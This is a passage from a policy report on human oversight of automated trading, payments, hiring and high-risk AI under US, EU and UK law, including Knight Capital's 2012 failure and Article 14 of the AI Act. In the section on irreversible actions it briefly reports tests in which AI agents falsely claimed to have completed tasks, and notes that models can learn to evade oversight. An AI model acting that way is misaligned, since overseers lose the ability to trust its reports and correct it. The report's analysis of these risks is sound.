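This is a good reason to insist on an answerable person, but it does not settle where in the process that person should be. The law's reference to those who plan an attack fits both the commander who sets the radar drone's limits and the operator who selects the target. The operator may also be blamed for a decision that the software and time pressure largely determined.

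Another reason to require a human operator is that a person may show restraint. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming US missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the alarm to be false. A person can also decline to attack a target that the rules permit, and an evaluation that counts only the machine's errors would miss that benefit. But people do not always hold back. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. They believed it was descending towards them, although the ship's system had recorded it climbing.

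Human decisions can also slow a crisis down. Two automated forces might respond to each other faster than their commanders could follow. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame at the research organisation RAND in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. One game is only suggestive, but the mechanism is plausible. A pause for approval could help even if the reviewer rarely rejects anything, because it gives other people time to communicate or change their orders.

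Waiting for human approval can be fatal to a ship with seconds to stop an incoming missile. The case for requiring approval is much stronger for nuclear weapons, because a mistaken launch would be catastrophic and irreversible, and a country whose forces can survive a first strike has less need to respond within minutes.

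## Financial rules and the named person behind automated trades and payments

Trading software sends orders to stock exchanges far faster than a person could approve each one, so financial regulators mostly make a named person responsible for the controls on the software. Payment law was originally based on the customer's consent to each payment, which is harder to apply when an AI agent does the buying.

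### Limits before every order

The main US rule is Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted it in November 2010. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), it covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through the broker's connection.

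The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject certain orders before they reach the market. These are orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an abnormal price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must keep these financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so it cannot rely on a customer's assurance that the customer's software is safe.

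People supervise the controls but do not approve the orders. Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades, the broker reviews the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive certifies annually that the controls comply with the rule. In *Market Access Rule*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes periodic testing as the basis for that certification. An investigator examining a bad trade may find nobody who approved it, but will find that the chief executive certified the controls that let it through.

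### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The rule had applied for about a year when Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for roughly a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in Knight's order router, software that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to the market. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter told Power Peg when it had filled the customer's order and should stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. The failure then unfolded as follows:

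1. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers in stages. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.
2. From 8:01 on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted before the market opened at 9:30.
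3. Seven servers handled the morning's orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market for customers whose orders it had already filled.
4. Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router was still trading. At one point it removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had unintentionally sold about $3.15 billion of others.

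Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened. Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account but had not linked it to any control that could block orders. The monitoring screen sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy. Knight nominally had people who could monitor the system and intervene, but they took 45 minutes to stop it.

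### Which design would have stopped it

Nobody could have approved the router's orders one at a time, because it was making about 1,500 trades a second. A reviewer could have read the 212 customer orders, but would have rightly approved them because they were all genuine. The error came afterwards, so an approval gate for customer orders would not have caught it.

| Check | Likely effect on 1 August |
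|---|---|
| A person approves each customer order | None, because the orders were genuine |
| A person approves each order the router sends | Normal trading becomes impossible |
| A second technician checks the installation | Could have found the missed server before trading began |
| Software compares orders leaving the router with orders entering it | Could have stopped the excess orders soon after they started |
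| A capital limit blocks further orders | Caps the position, at a level that depends on the limit |
| Staff have clear instructions on when to disconnect | Probably shortens the 45 minutes |

Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion in total. If they grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million within the first second and $100 million after about 40 seconds. If losses were proportional to the position, a working $100 million limit would have reduced the loss to about $7 million. These are rough estimates, and a limit as low as $2 million might have interrupted legitimate business because the account held positions from several sources. Knight knew how to build this kind of control, since it already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

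The SEC also thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. This check also relies on a person, but it is much easier than approving trades. The second technician would only have had to check whether the new code was on all eight servers, with enough time to do so and no machine's suggestion to defer to.

The Market Access Rule already required limits that block orders, so Knight's failure also shows that a signature guarantees little. When the rule took effect, Knight's compliance review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Knight did not assess what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Staff later disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that the controls existed. In March 2012 eight senior employees signed statements supporting the chief executive's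 certificate. The certificate said only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The chief executive did not notice this drafting error, though better wording would not have changed what happened on 1 August.

People can therefore rubber-stamp a yearly certificate as well as individual decisions. But better paperwork would not have spared Knight from liability, because its main violation was the lack of working controls. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement in the first enforcement action under the rule. Knight's trading loss was nearly 40 times larger and gave other brokers a stronger reason than the fine to connect their limits to their order systems.

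### Testing and kill functions in the EU

The EU's counterpart is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard known as RTS 6 that supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets. It sets more detailed requirements than the US rule for what must happen before an algorithm trades. Firms must test algorithms away from live trading and set limits on their orders and positions. Someone designated by senior management must authorise each deployment or substantial update. Firms must also record who made and who approved each material software change, and test every year that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

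Once the algorithm is trading, the trader in charge and an independent risk team both monitor it, and alerts must arrive within five seconds. The firm also needs "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. That function alone might not have helped Knight much, because cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades or stop the software from sending new orders.

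A less well-known requirement in RTS 6 would have been more useful at Knight. After a preset number of repeated executions, the trading system must disable itself until a designated staff member turns it back on. Knight's router kept trading until someone worked out how to stop it.

RTS 6 requires human approval for individual trades only when automatic controls have already blocked the order. The firm may still send a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, but its risk team must first verify it and a designated individual must authorise it. That individual sees few cases and has a reason to be suspicious of each one, so careless approval should be less likely than from someone who sees thousands of routine requests.

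The standard also gives firms an incentive to add a human. Its main testing and authorisation duties apply only to algorithms that lead to the execution of orders, not to software that only decides what to buy or sell if people then execute the orders by non-automated means. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to prevent another failure like Knight's, since staff who place orders by hand cannot flood a market. But it resembles the Pentagon's lighter treatment of weapons whose operators select each target. A firm could avoid these duties by having an agent choose the investments and a trader enter them, even if the trader enters whatever the agent recommends.

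It is unclear whether firms do this. Manual entry would ruin a strategy that depends on speed, but it would be little trouble for an agent that makes a few investment decisions a day. A click that sends the order automatically might not qualify for the exemption.

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

Britain also makes executives personally accountable. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a financial firm divides responsibility for its business among named managers, whom the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) must approve. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in the area it covers. The regime does not require managers to approve individual transactions.

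In *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, Mills (2026) argues that personal accountability could deter firms from treating fines as a cost of growth. Mills thinks the accountability regime works well while AI assists people or makes recommendations. Applying it becomes more complicated when AI prepares actions for a human to authorise, and much harder when AI acts within set limits and the human only monitors it. At that stage, the firm may struggle to produce evidence of "meaningful human control".

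The regime does not require an approval gate, but a cautious manager who does not know what counts as reasonable steps for an agent could reasonably conclude that a gate is legally safer because it leaves the clearest records. The log would be a poor defence, though, if the FCA asked how many errors the reviewers had caught. Firms told the review that they wanted clearer guidance on reasonable steps, not a different regime. If that guidance accepted tested limits and monitoring, managers would have less reason to add approvals just to create a record.

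### Consent to each payment

Payment law requires more of the individual customer. The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires strong customer authentication for most online payments, which means customers must confirm who they are with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For online purchases, the bank also links the confirmation to the exact amount and payee, so it becomes invalid if either changes.

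This human checkpoint appears to reduce fraud. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in 2024 that payments with strong authentication had lower fraud rates, especially for cards. Card fraud was about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the requirement may not apply, though international payments may also be riskier for other reasons. The check may work because it mainly establishes that the right person is present, which doesn't depend on that person's judgment. It protects much less against a swindler who persuades the customer to approve the payment.

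Under the directive, if a customer denies having authorised a payment, the bank's record that someone used the card or phone is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised it.

The rules already allow some payments without fresh approval. With many subscriptions, the customer authenticates the initial agreement and the merchant collects later payments. The customer can still ask for a refund within eight weeks if the agreement left the amount open and the charge is higher than they could reasonably have expected.

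Subscriptions are an imperfect model for an agent that shops around, because the customer may not know the merchant in advance. Mills says Britain's payment rules were written for a human approver. Under open banking, which lets other firms access a customer's bank account, the customer must consent by clicking "approve". Britain has no standard way to delegate wider financial authority to an agent, and no register that banks could use to tell a genuine agent from an impostor. Elsewhere, agents already make payments. The review reports that Alipay, the Chinese payment service, processed 120 million transactions initiated by agents in one week of February 2026.

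Mills also predicts that, if the law stays unclear, a firm that cannot tell who is liable for losses caused by someone else's agent will probably demand its own human confirmation at every step, even if the customer has authorised the agent in advance. This supports the idea that legal pressure leads firms to build approval gates, though only as a forecast. The pressure here would come from uncertainty about who is liable, which lawmakers could reduce without changing any requirement for human control.

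### What a signed mandate proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with more than 60 partner organisations, is meant to let customers delegate purchases and still prove what they authorised. It uses mandates, digital records that a user signs with a cryptographic key. Anyone who checks the signature can detect a later change to the record.

In the version Google first published, a user who is present signs the final basket after the agent has collected the items and the merchant has committed to the contents and price. The merchant can then prove that the user's key authorised that exact purchase. This is close to the older model of consent to each payment.

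If the user will be absent, they sign an "intent mandate" in advance that sets conditions for the purchase. Suppose a user wants two concert tickets for at most €200 in total, and the tickets go on sale at three in the morning. The agent can buy them while the user sleeps. The merchant can prove that the user authorised a purchase on those terms, but not that the user saw these particular tickets. The card network and the bank receive a separate payment mandate, which shows that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

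If the merchant tries to charge €260, software can compare the charge with the mandate and refuse it. But if the agent falls for a fraudulent listing and pays €190 for worthless tickets, the purchase meets every condition that software can easily check. The mandate limits the loss but doesn't detect the fraud. A user who saw the listing might have noticed something wrong, or might have been fooled too.

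A price ceiling in a mandate is more useful than an entry in an approval log because it limits the damage as well as recording the human decision, provided someone in the payment chain enforces it. Software can enforce a maximum price or an expiry date much more reliably than a request for "good seats". The user's signature does not show that they read the terms, although someone who signs once for several purchases has less cause for approval fatigue than someone who confirms each one.

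The protocol alone cannot determine who should bear the loss when a purchase meets the conditions but goes wrong. It lets merchants require the user to return and confirm a purchase, and they may do so routinely if liability remains unclear. Users would then have to be present for purchases that were meant to go through in their absence.

### Agents inside brokerage firms

US brokers have few rules written specifically for AI agents. FINRA's December 2025 guidance, *GenAI*, lists agents acting "without human validation and approval" among the risks. It suggests firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them, but leaves the choice to each firm. In a January 2026 post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, included agents that execute trades among the types that firms were beginning to explore. The post created no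 new requirements.

FINRA's next annual report, published on 7 December 2026, makes more specific suggestions, including narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). Most of these restrict what an agent can do rather than add a reviewer. But an agent without access to the trading system can still recommend trades, and a person then has to place them, so restricting access would also create a human decision for every trade.

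Some retail brokers are giving agents more access. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to their brokerage accounts in May 2026. Robinhood treats the agents as third-party tools and says it does not control, supervise or audit them. In June, seven Democratic members of Congress wrote to the SEC, arguing that this description could let platforms avoid normal investor protections.

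The Market Access Rule's limits still apply to whichever broker sends an order to the exchange, regardless of how Robinhood describes the agents, so they should block a flood of orders like Knight's. But brokers set those limits to contain their own exposure and prevent large errors. An agent could lose a customer's $20,000 in savings through a series of bad trades of ordinary size without reaching any of those limits.

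## Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The Market Access Rule requires brokers to put working limits on trading software, and people mainly supervise those limits. The EU AI Act places more emphasis on human oversight itself. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It doesn't specify what share of errors those people must catch or how a regulator should judge effectiveness, so firms have to guess what evidence an inspector will accept.

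### What Article 14 requires

The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control. The same applies to AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment under other EU laws, as many medical devices do.

According to the text published by the European Commission, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include risk management, data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. A provider therefore can't skip accuracy testing just because a human will check the output.

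Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a recruitment agent could build in a button that stops all outgoing emails and specify that the employer review rejected candidates daily.

The provider must also enable the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

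1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system recommends decisions for people to take.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

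The second item requires only awareness, and a reviewer who knows about automation bias may still defer to the machine.

None of the five abilities requires a person to approve each action. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) says that Article 14 "requires that a human be able to override", not that a human be present. A supervisor who can follow the agent's work, stop it and reverse its output could have all five without approving anything in advance.

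*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that even these abilities may be unrealistic for agents. An automatic shutdown needs triggers specified in advance, and a rollback needs a safe state to return to. If a recruitment agent has wrongly rejected 500 people by email, pressing the stop button protects later candidates but does not help those already rejected.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 requires two competent people to separately confirm each match made by a remote biometric identification system before the deployer acts on it. Such systems identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a station camera with a database. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the system's log must identify the two people who checked the match and record when the system was in use, which database it searched and what input produced the match.

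A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, they will both confirm only 4%. But two people looking at the same blurred picture of a lookalike will often make the same mistake, and the combined figure could be close to 20%. Working separately stops the second reviewer from copying the first, but it doesn't prevent errors caused by the picture itself.

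EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception could remove the check where people most need it.

### Logs and competent overseers

Article 12 is less specific about what other high-risk systems must log. They must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. The article does not require the logs to name a reviewer.

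Firms can easily read more into the Act than it requires. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished set of compliance notes, lists the identity of the people involved in human oversight among the minimum contents of a high-risk system's log. This extends a rule about biometric matches to every high-risk system. One company's draft is weak evidence, but the error favours designs that attach a name to each decision.

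A name may not be very informative anyway. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs capture inputs, outputs and errors but miss how people exercised oversight. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the Commission-hosted forum Futurium, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, the organisation may need to show what the clinician saw, what confidence score the system gave and which model version produced it. Those details would help an investigator judge the decision as well as identify who made it.

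Article 26 sets the duties of deployers, such as an employer using a recruitment agent. The employer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, follow the provider's instructions, monitor the agent, suspend it if it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. The Act describes the overseer's qualifications only in general terms. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody tells companies exactly how to provide oversight or who the overseer should be.

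*Regulating AI Agents* considers the deployer's duties too light, because the deployer controls an agent's tools and permissions. It reads the Act as requiring the provider to specify oversight measures but not requiring the deployer to implement them. The gap may be narrower, since the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, which can include those measures. However, the paper doubts that this duty extends to complex oversight arrangements.

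### The revised timetable

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The amendments left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. A firm that builds an approval gate today may be preparing for the Act, but it is not yet bound by Article 14.

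A provider that lawfully placed at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

This gives a provider a reason to release a system early and avoid changing its design, even if a redesign would give overseers better tools. This advantage may not last long for agents, because their providers often replace the underlying model and regulators might treat that as a significant change.

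### An agent that screens job applicants

A typical recruitment agent screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews and drafts rejection emails. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini et al.) classifies such an agent as high-risk, regardless of how its provider describes the technology.

Suppose an employer's agent proposes to reject 2,000 applicants for a graduate scheme. For each of the five abilities, some evidence is easy to produce and some would be more convincing:

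| What overseers must be able to do | Easy to show an inspector | More convincing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the agent | Training certificates and a dashboard | Recruiters notice when the agent starts rejecting everyone with a foreign degree |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A slide about it in the training course | Recruiters reject bad recommendations planted as a test |
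| Interpret the output | A written guide to the scores | Recruiters can explain why two similar candidates scored differently |
| Override or reverse a result | A button that restores a candidate | Recruiters use it, and usually for the right candidates |
| Stop the agent | A stop button | In a drill, staff halt a faulty batch before the emails leave |

An approval log belongs in the middle column. Article 14 does not require one for recruitment, but the employer may want one and have a recruiter click "approve" on every rejection. In this invented example, there are 2,000 rejections, and approving them at ten seconds each takes about five and a half hours. Of these rejections, 60 (3%) are wrong, and a recruiter working at that speed reverses six of the 60.

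The recruiter could instead spend the same time on the 100 rejected candidates closest to the cut-off, with more than three minutes for each. If half of the wrongful rejections were in that group and the recruiter caught 70% of those, the employer would correct 21 wrongful rejections. The inspector would then find no individual human decision for the other 1,900 candidates, even though this design prevented more harm.

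That result depends on where the agent makes its mistakes. With these numbers, the closer review does better only if the group of 100 contains more than about one in seven of the wrongful rejections. An agent that misread foreign degrees might place candidates who hold them far below the cut-off, where nobody would review their rejections. The employer could guard against this by having the recruiter read a random sample of the remaining rejections.

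### Irreversible actions and the limits of later review

In both designs, the recruiter acts before the emails go out. Nannini and colleagues argue that the Act requires this only in some cases. They describe three kinds of oversight: reviewing actions afterwards, intervening while the agent carries them out, and monitoring the system continuously.

People need a way to intervene in real time, not just review afterwards, when an action is irreversible and the provider's risk assessment finds that this leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The paper's examples of irreversible actions are sending emails to third parties, making financial transactions, changing live databases and deploying code. The paper suggests confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, undo functions where feasible, and limits on the agent's autonomy that the deployer can adjust.

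Irreversibility alone therefore does not make an approval gate compulsory. The paper interprets "appropriate and proportionate" to mean that human intervention before a decision is "not universally mandated", except for biometric matches. Sending an interview invitation to the wrong candidate is irreversible but does little harm. A wrongful rejection is more serious, because the employer may have filled the post by the time an auditor notices. Holding rejection emails for two days would give recruiters time to intervene without requiring them to approve each one.

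Later review is also unreliable if it depends on the agent's account of its work. The paper cites tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported completing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. It also warns that training can teach a model to evade oversight, so instructing the model to cooperate is not enough. An employer would do better to check rejections against the mail server's records than against the agent's summary.

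Gates also have a practical drawback. If the agent stops completely whenever one action awaits approval, the employer will be tempted to require approval for fewer actions. The paper proposes pausing only the actions that depend on the one under review. The agent could keep arranging other interviews while a recruiter considered a disputed rejection, and software would reassess the paused actions before they ran.

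In one interpretation by compliance specialists, the provider's risk assessment determines which kind of oversight an agent needs, so later review can be enough when the remaining risk is acceptable. Courts have not yet tested this interpretation.

### What the draft standard is meant to settle

European standards bodies are drafting a technical standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, to turn Article 14 into more specific requirements. If the EU cites the final version in its Official Journal, providers who follow the standard will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Other providers can still show compliance in another way.

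DIN, the German standards body, published the English draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, and the public comment period ended on 7 October. The standard appears to have still been a draft in early December. In May, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) released a companion draft for comment, prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, which covers logging.

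The Commission wanted to link the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, chose fixed dates, so providers may have to comply with Article 14 before the standard is ready.

The table of contents published by DIN divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Approval of every action is not a separate category. Biometric identification has its own chapter, with headings on technical measures to block unreviewed matches and on reviewer independence.

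Other headings cover the time available to react, overloaded overseers and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Another covers limits to residual risk when the deployer implements the measures, which suggests that the standard will restrict how much risk a provider may leave for the deployer's staff to manage.

Employers may get less direct help from the standard, because BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The draft also has a heading on testing for automation bias. If the final text requires providers to measure how often overseers accept wrong recommendations, providers will find it harder to defend an approval step that involves no real review. A requirement only to document that a test took place would change much less.

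### Whether the Act encourages empty gates

The argument that it does depends mostly on how firms will prove compliance. Providers usually assess their own high-risk systems, and regulators do not approve them before sale. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance tests to range from checklists to experiments. A checklist might cover whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they detected errors and overrode them correctly.

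Checklists are cheap, but ineffective oversight can pass them. Experiments are expensive, and their results may not apply to another workplace. A firm may also need to repeat the experiments when its software or staff change. According to the paper, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant without concrete standards.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes verifying Article 14 by checking that an operator can take control at any time and that the system keeps an audit trail. An approval gate with a log would help a firm pass both checks, whatever its reviewers' catch rate.

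At least some developers already present gates as a way to meet Article 14. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), which describes a framework for controlling agents and a commercial product that implements part of it, calls a pause for human approval a "direct implementation" of the article. It also warns that sending every action to a reviewer "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose".

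A human approval step that provides no real check falls short of Article 14, which explicitly requires oversight to be effective and to aim to reduce risk. Article 26 also requires overseers to have competence and authority. A recruiter who has ten seconds per candidate and no realistic chance to examine the CV would struggle to meet these requirements.

Baum and Laux (2026) go further in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, arguing that oversight is a switch, which lets someone outside the process change its course, rather than a gate. On this view, a person who clicks "approve" on every decision without real judgment is part of the process and does not oversee it. The employer would still need someone with the time and authority to notice that the approvals involved no judgment.

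The Act does not separate the roles so sharply. Its clause on automation bias mentions systems that recommend decisions for people to make, so some overseers are evidently meant to be decision-makers as well. The biometric rule requires human approval before action. Baum and Laux accept that one person can have both roles, but they warn of conflicts of interest and automation bias, and suggest adding an independent overseer at a higher level.

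The wording of Article 14 better supports the view that it forbids empty gates. Whether that deters firms from using them will depend on enforcement. National authorities will be able to demand a provider's documentation and data, but the Act does not specify what share of errors an overseer must catch. A cautious firm may therefore add a gate just to create a record, even though the Act appears to allow alternatives such as intervention after an alert. Limits set in advance may also count towards compliance, as *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues.

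The first inspections could affect how firms comply more than the wording of the Act does. If inspectors accept a log of approvals as evidence of human oversight, other firms will copy the practice. But an employer with only 2,000 logged clicks will be unable to answer if inspectors ask how many planted errors its reviewers caught.

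## Rules on automated decisions that lapse when a human is involved

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight, but several other laws apply only to decisions made without a human, so a firm can avoid the duties they impose by adding a person to the process. Whether that person must do anything useful depends on how the law defines involvement and whether anyone can check it.

### What Article 22 requires of an automated decision

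Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts solely automated decisions with significant effects, such as loan refusals. A lender may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, EU or national law authorises it, or the applicant explicitly consents. If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the applicant ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. It must also explain the logic involved.

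These duties lapse if a loan officer takes a real part in the decision, although the rest of the GDPR still applies. Some of the duties are meant to prevent errors. For example, a national law that authorises automated decisions must require appropriate statistical methods and measures to reduce mistakes and discrimination. A lender might therefore drop these protections by adding an officer who approves every refusal, even though such an officer gives applicants no real protection.

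In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned that a firm cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

### When a score is already the decision

Lenders often buy credit scores from another company, which makes it harder to say where the decision happens. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union and usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. It was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

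A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. A narrower reading would have left a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score because the bank made the decision, and the bank could not have explained it because it generally did not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

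After this ruling, having a person make the final decision is a weaker defence. A company whose agent scores tenants for landlords can't defend itself by pointing to the landlord's signature if landlords nearly always follow the score. But the Court did not say how heavily a decision must depend on a score for the rule to apply. Its argument about the gap also concerned three separate parties, so it applies less clearly to an employer that runs its own scoring software and could explain the scores itself.

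The test covers both a bank that follows a very good score and a bank whose staff follow a score without thinking. This breadth is reasonable for a rule that gives people a right to an explanation.

### How the reforms changed the test

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with new Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Firms no longer need to rely on one of Article 22's exceptions for most such decisions, but they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

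A nominal reviewer is therefore harder to defend in Britain than before. Firms also gain less from having one, because a firm without a reviewer now faces safeguards rather than a near-ban.

The EU has not changed its test. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a wider data bill, separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI that delayed the high-risk duties. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a conditional permission. The member states' compromise text of April 2026 kept the prohibition, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The compromise clarified only that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

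That clarification could reduce the incentive for nominal review, because a lender that could rely more easily on the contract exception would have less need to claim that a person decided. The clarification is not yet law. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament still had to settle its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

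### What British employers thought they were doing

The best evidence of how firms apply these rules comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, which examined automated recruitment. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers viewed scores on a dashboard and picked candidates by hand. But the ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

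In one of the ICO's case studies, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score but concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. A successful candidate in the same process may get a careful human assessment.

The ICO's *Key findings* report that employers who wrongly thought they were not making automated decisions had not put the required safeguards in place. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision, which the ICO considered a good basis to build on. Where firms had intended to stay outside the rules, the ICO saw a tension between hiring quickly and giving each candidate a real review at each stage.

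The ICO's findings are evidence that a nominal reviewer can take the place of other protections, though the ICO doesn't say how many employers were involved and didn't study outcomes or harm to candidates. Some employers seem to have misunderstood the law, and the findings don't show how many added a reviewer to avoid it.

The displaced safeguards may also have been weak. The ICO describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Reading each one for three minutes would take 500 hours. If the company lets the software decide and 5% of the 9,900 rejected candidates ask for a review lasting 20 minutes, the work falls to 165 hours. But if wrongly rejected candidates are no more likely than others to complain, the company will look again at only 5% of its mistakes. A reviewer who checked every application and caught more than 5% of the mistakes would prevent more harm.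 (The percentages and reading times are invented.)

Official statistics don't show how common the practice is. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024. It adds that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support", and infers that many systems retain some human involvement. The ICO's recruitment findings suggest that some of those descriptions are wrong.

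The ICO also does not count the people who configure a scoring model as involved in its decisions, because they do their work long before any real candidate applies. By that reasoning, the refund shop's manager, who sets a ceiling and leaves the rest to software, would not count as involved in any particular decision. Firms that want to avoid the rules must involve a person in each case, even if better limits or testing would prevent more errors.

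Simple filters are an exception. If software rejects everyone who answers "no" to a question about the right to work in the UK, the ICO does not consider the result a decision, even though an applicant who ticks the wrong box can lose the job. This is because the software is applying a fixed rule without evaluating the candidate.

The ICO opened a consultation on its draft general guidance on automated decisions in March 2026, and the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later that year.

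### 391 employers in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit for race and gender bias every year, publish it and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

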